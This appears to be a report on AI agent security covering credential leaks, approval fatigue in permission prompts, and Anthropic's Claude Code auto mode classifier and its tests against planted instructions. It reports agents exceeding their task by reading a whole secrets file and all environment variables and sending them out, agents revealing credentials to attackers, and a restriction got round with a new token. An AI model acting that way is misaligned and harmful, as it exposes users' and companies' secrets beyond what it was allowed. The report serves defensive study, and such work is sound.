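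Kirk and Daly report no success rates, and some models refused similar requests. In IT Brew's *How Okta exposed open source AI agents’ security flaws*, Kirk says an attacker has to work "long and slow". In the Telegram test, the attacker spoke to the agent as its owner, so it wasn't an indirect injection. The test shows that the chat account is itself a powerful credential, because whoever controls it can use everything the agent can reach.

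An agent can also expose secrets when no attacker is involved. TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'* describes an incident found by NordLayer, which sells the monitoring product that recorded it. An engineer asked a coding assistant to review software changes, and the project's instructions directed it to a GitLab token in an environment file. The same file held production passwords and logins for the company's personnel and business data systems. In ten sessions over three weeks, the assistant read the whole file and sent its contents to an outside AI service. When it worked on a copy of the project without the file, it read all the computer's environment variables instead.

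TechRadar does not report that anyone misused the passwords. The risk depended partly on how the AI service stored what it received. The task needed one token, but the assistant received many more credentials because the company kept them in one place. A separate, narrowly scoped token would have prevented most of the exposure.

In NordLayer's second case, a company's MCP connection kept an assistant out of the company's internal documentation. An employee asked whether a new access token would work instead, and it did. The restriction applied only to the MCP connection. A company that limits an agent's connection also has to limit the credentials its employees can create for the agent.

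### Whether people notice a harmful request

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Most prompts are for harmless commands, so the high approval rate doesn't by itself prove that users are careless. A better test is whether they notice a harmful command.

Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one approval prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Developers might be more careful on their own computers, because the testers worked in a test environment where a mistake wouldn't harm them. But a planted instruction may lead to a much less obviously dangerous request, such as the upload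 in the status-report task.

In Wu and colleagues' survey, 64% of developers said they often approved at least one kind of action without close review. The share was highest for using the internet or connected services (36%) and lowest for reading secrets or other sensitive files (21%). Among developers who carefully reviewed the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance.

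Knowing about the danger didn't seem to make developers more careful either. Among those who knew of a security or privacy problem with agents, 70% often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The difference remained when Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, so it doesn't seem to arise only because heavy users hear about more problems and approve more actions.

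The prompts are partly to blame. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* finds that weak user review contributed to 105 of its 290 reports of agents misusing files. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt did not give the user enough information. A request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, for example, but the user can't see what the script will do. (Some reports involved both problems.)

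Rules written in advance may not work better than individual approvals. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Rules the participants wrote themselves blocked fewer unwanted actions than either individual approvals or an automated reviewer. Participants had explicitly approved most of the unwanted actions that occurred.

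Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115. They conclude that software should not treat repeated approval as a lasting preference, because it may only reflect fatigue. Kirk and Daly illustrate the risk with a test in which a user had once chosen "always allow" for some items in the Mac's password store, and the agent later used that permission to give an attacker the Wi-Fi password.

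### Replacing the reviewer with a classifier

Claude Code originally asked for approval before every file change and shell command, so a user couldn't start a long task and walk away, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). Users could turn on the sandbox, but Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says it needs new configuration for each capability. They could also turn off the approval prompts, and by mid-2026 a quarter of interactive sessions started with them off. About half of the active command-line users had written rules that let some shell commands run without asking. Many of these rules allowed an interpreter such as Python, which can run any program.

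In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans. In this mode, a classifier checks each tool call and blocks those it classifies as destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. Auto mode ignores permission rules that would let any program run. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. In October, Anthropic announced that it would extend the default to most of its other Claude apps.

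In the study with paid testers, auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89%). The testers stopped only six that it missed, so requiring approval from both would have raised the total to 943. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence because users chose their own modes and may have used them for different work.

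Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test 72 planted-text scenarios, ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three recent Claude models with auto mode on. But even with permission checks off, the average success rate was only 0.09%, so the models themselves resisted nearly all the attacks and auto mode had little left to stop. The attackers had optimised their text against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and did not adapt it to the models in the test. The same attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with full access, and 5.83% of the time with Codex's automated reviewer.

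Apollo Research, an AI safety company, gave the classifier a more demanding test by inserting attacks into recordings of real coding sessions. The classifier missed 12% of the attacks at first and 7% after Anthropic improved it. Some of the attacks were ones Anthropic had never seen, so the improvement did not come only from learning particular examples.

Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constant prompts, but wants more independent evidence that it stops planted instructions. In his example, a package's documentation says to use a second package to download model files before running the tests. The second package is malicious and sends out all the data it can reach. The command looks like normal set-up work, and Willison doubts that any version of auto mode could block it. He looks instead for ways to run agents without access to anything harmful.

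Auto mode is a guardrail, so it has the same basic weakness as the detectors that adaptive attackers defeated. Anthropic says auto mode does not eliminate risk and still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems. OpenAI's guide is stricter and says a reviewing model should never be the only protection against an action that must not happen automatically.

### Guidance and its evidence

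Current guidance on credentials largely agrees, though the evidence supporting it is limited. NVIDIA, OpenAI, Okta and Sophos all recommend restricting agents' permissions, keeping long-lived secrets away from agents, and using controls that work outside the model.

| Guidance | Evidence it gives | Publisher's interest |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | Six months of its own red-team assessments, without counts | Makes OpenShell, one of the sandboxes it recommends |
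| OpenAI | References to standards and security frameworks, but no test results | Sells agents to companies |
| Meta | Invented examples | Publishes its own guardrail software |
| McKerchar | Nasr and colleagues' attacks and Google's study of web pages | Sophos sells security products |
| Kirk and Daly | Okta's own tests, without success rates | Okta sells access management for agents |

Dartmouth has no product to promote, but its *Securing Agentic Workflows* restates NVIDIA's earlier advice on sandboxes and adds no new evidence. Such documents can therefore agree without independently confirming the advice.

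Standards for agents are still developing. OpenAI's guide refers to work by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which has a standards initiative for agents, and to lists of risks from OWASP, which publishes software security guidance. It also cites a draft proposal for how agents should prove their identity and obtain permission, which has not been approved as an internet standard. According to Kirk and Daly, OWASP considers it unclear whether there is any foolproof way to prevent prompt injection. David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre has similar doubts.

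The main disagreement is about how much to rely on human approval. McKerchar would approve safe, frequent actions automatically and have people confirm rare, irreversible ones with a passkey, so that an agent can't fake the confirmation. NVIDIA wants a company's most important prohibitions to hold even if a user approves an exception. Few testers rejected a clearly dangerous command, so NVIDIA's approach is safer for actions that no task should need, such as changing the agent's own security settings.

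None of these documents reports a trial that compares agents with and without narrow credentials or a proxy. The nearest evidence comes from NVIDIA's red team, which found that agents were much harder to attack when they ignored unauthorised users. Strict network limits slowed the team and made its attacks less reliable, but the limits did not protect credentials the agent could read, because the team persuaded some agents to reveal them in the chat.
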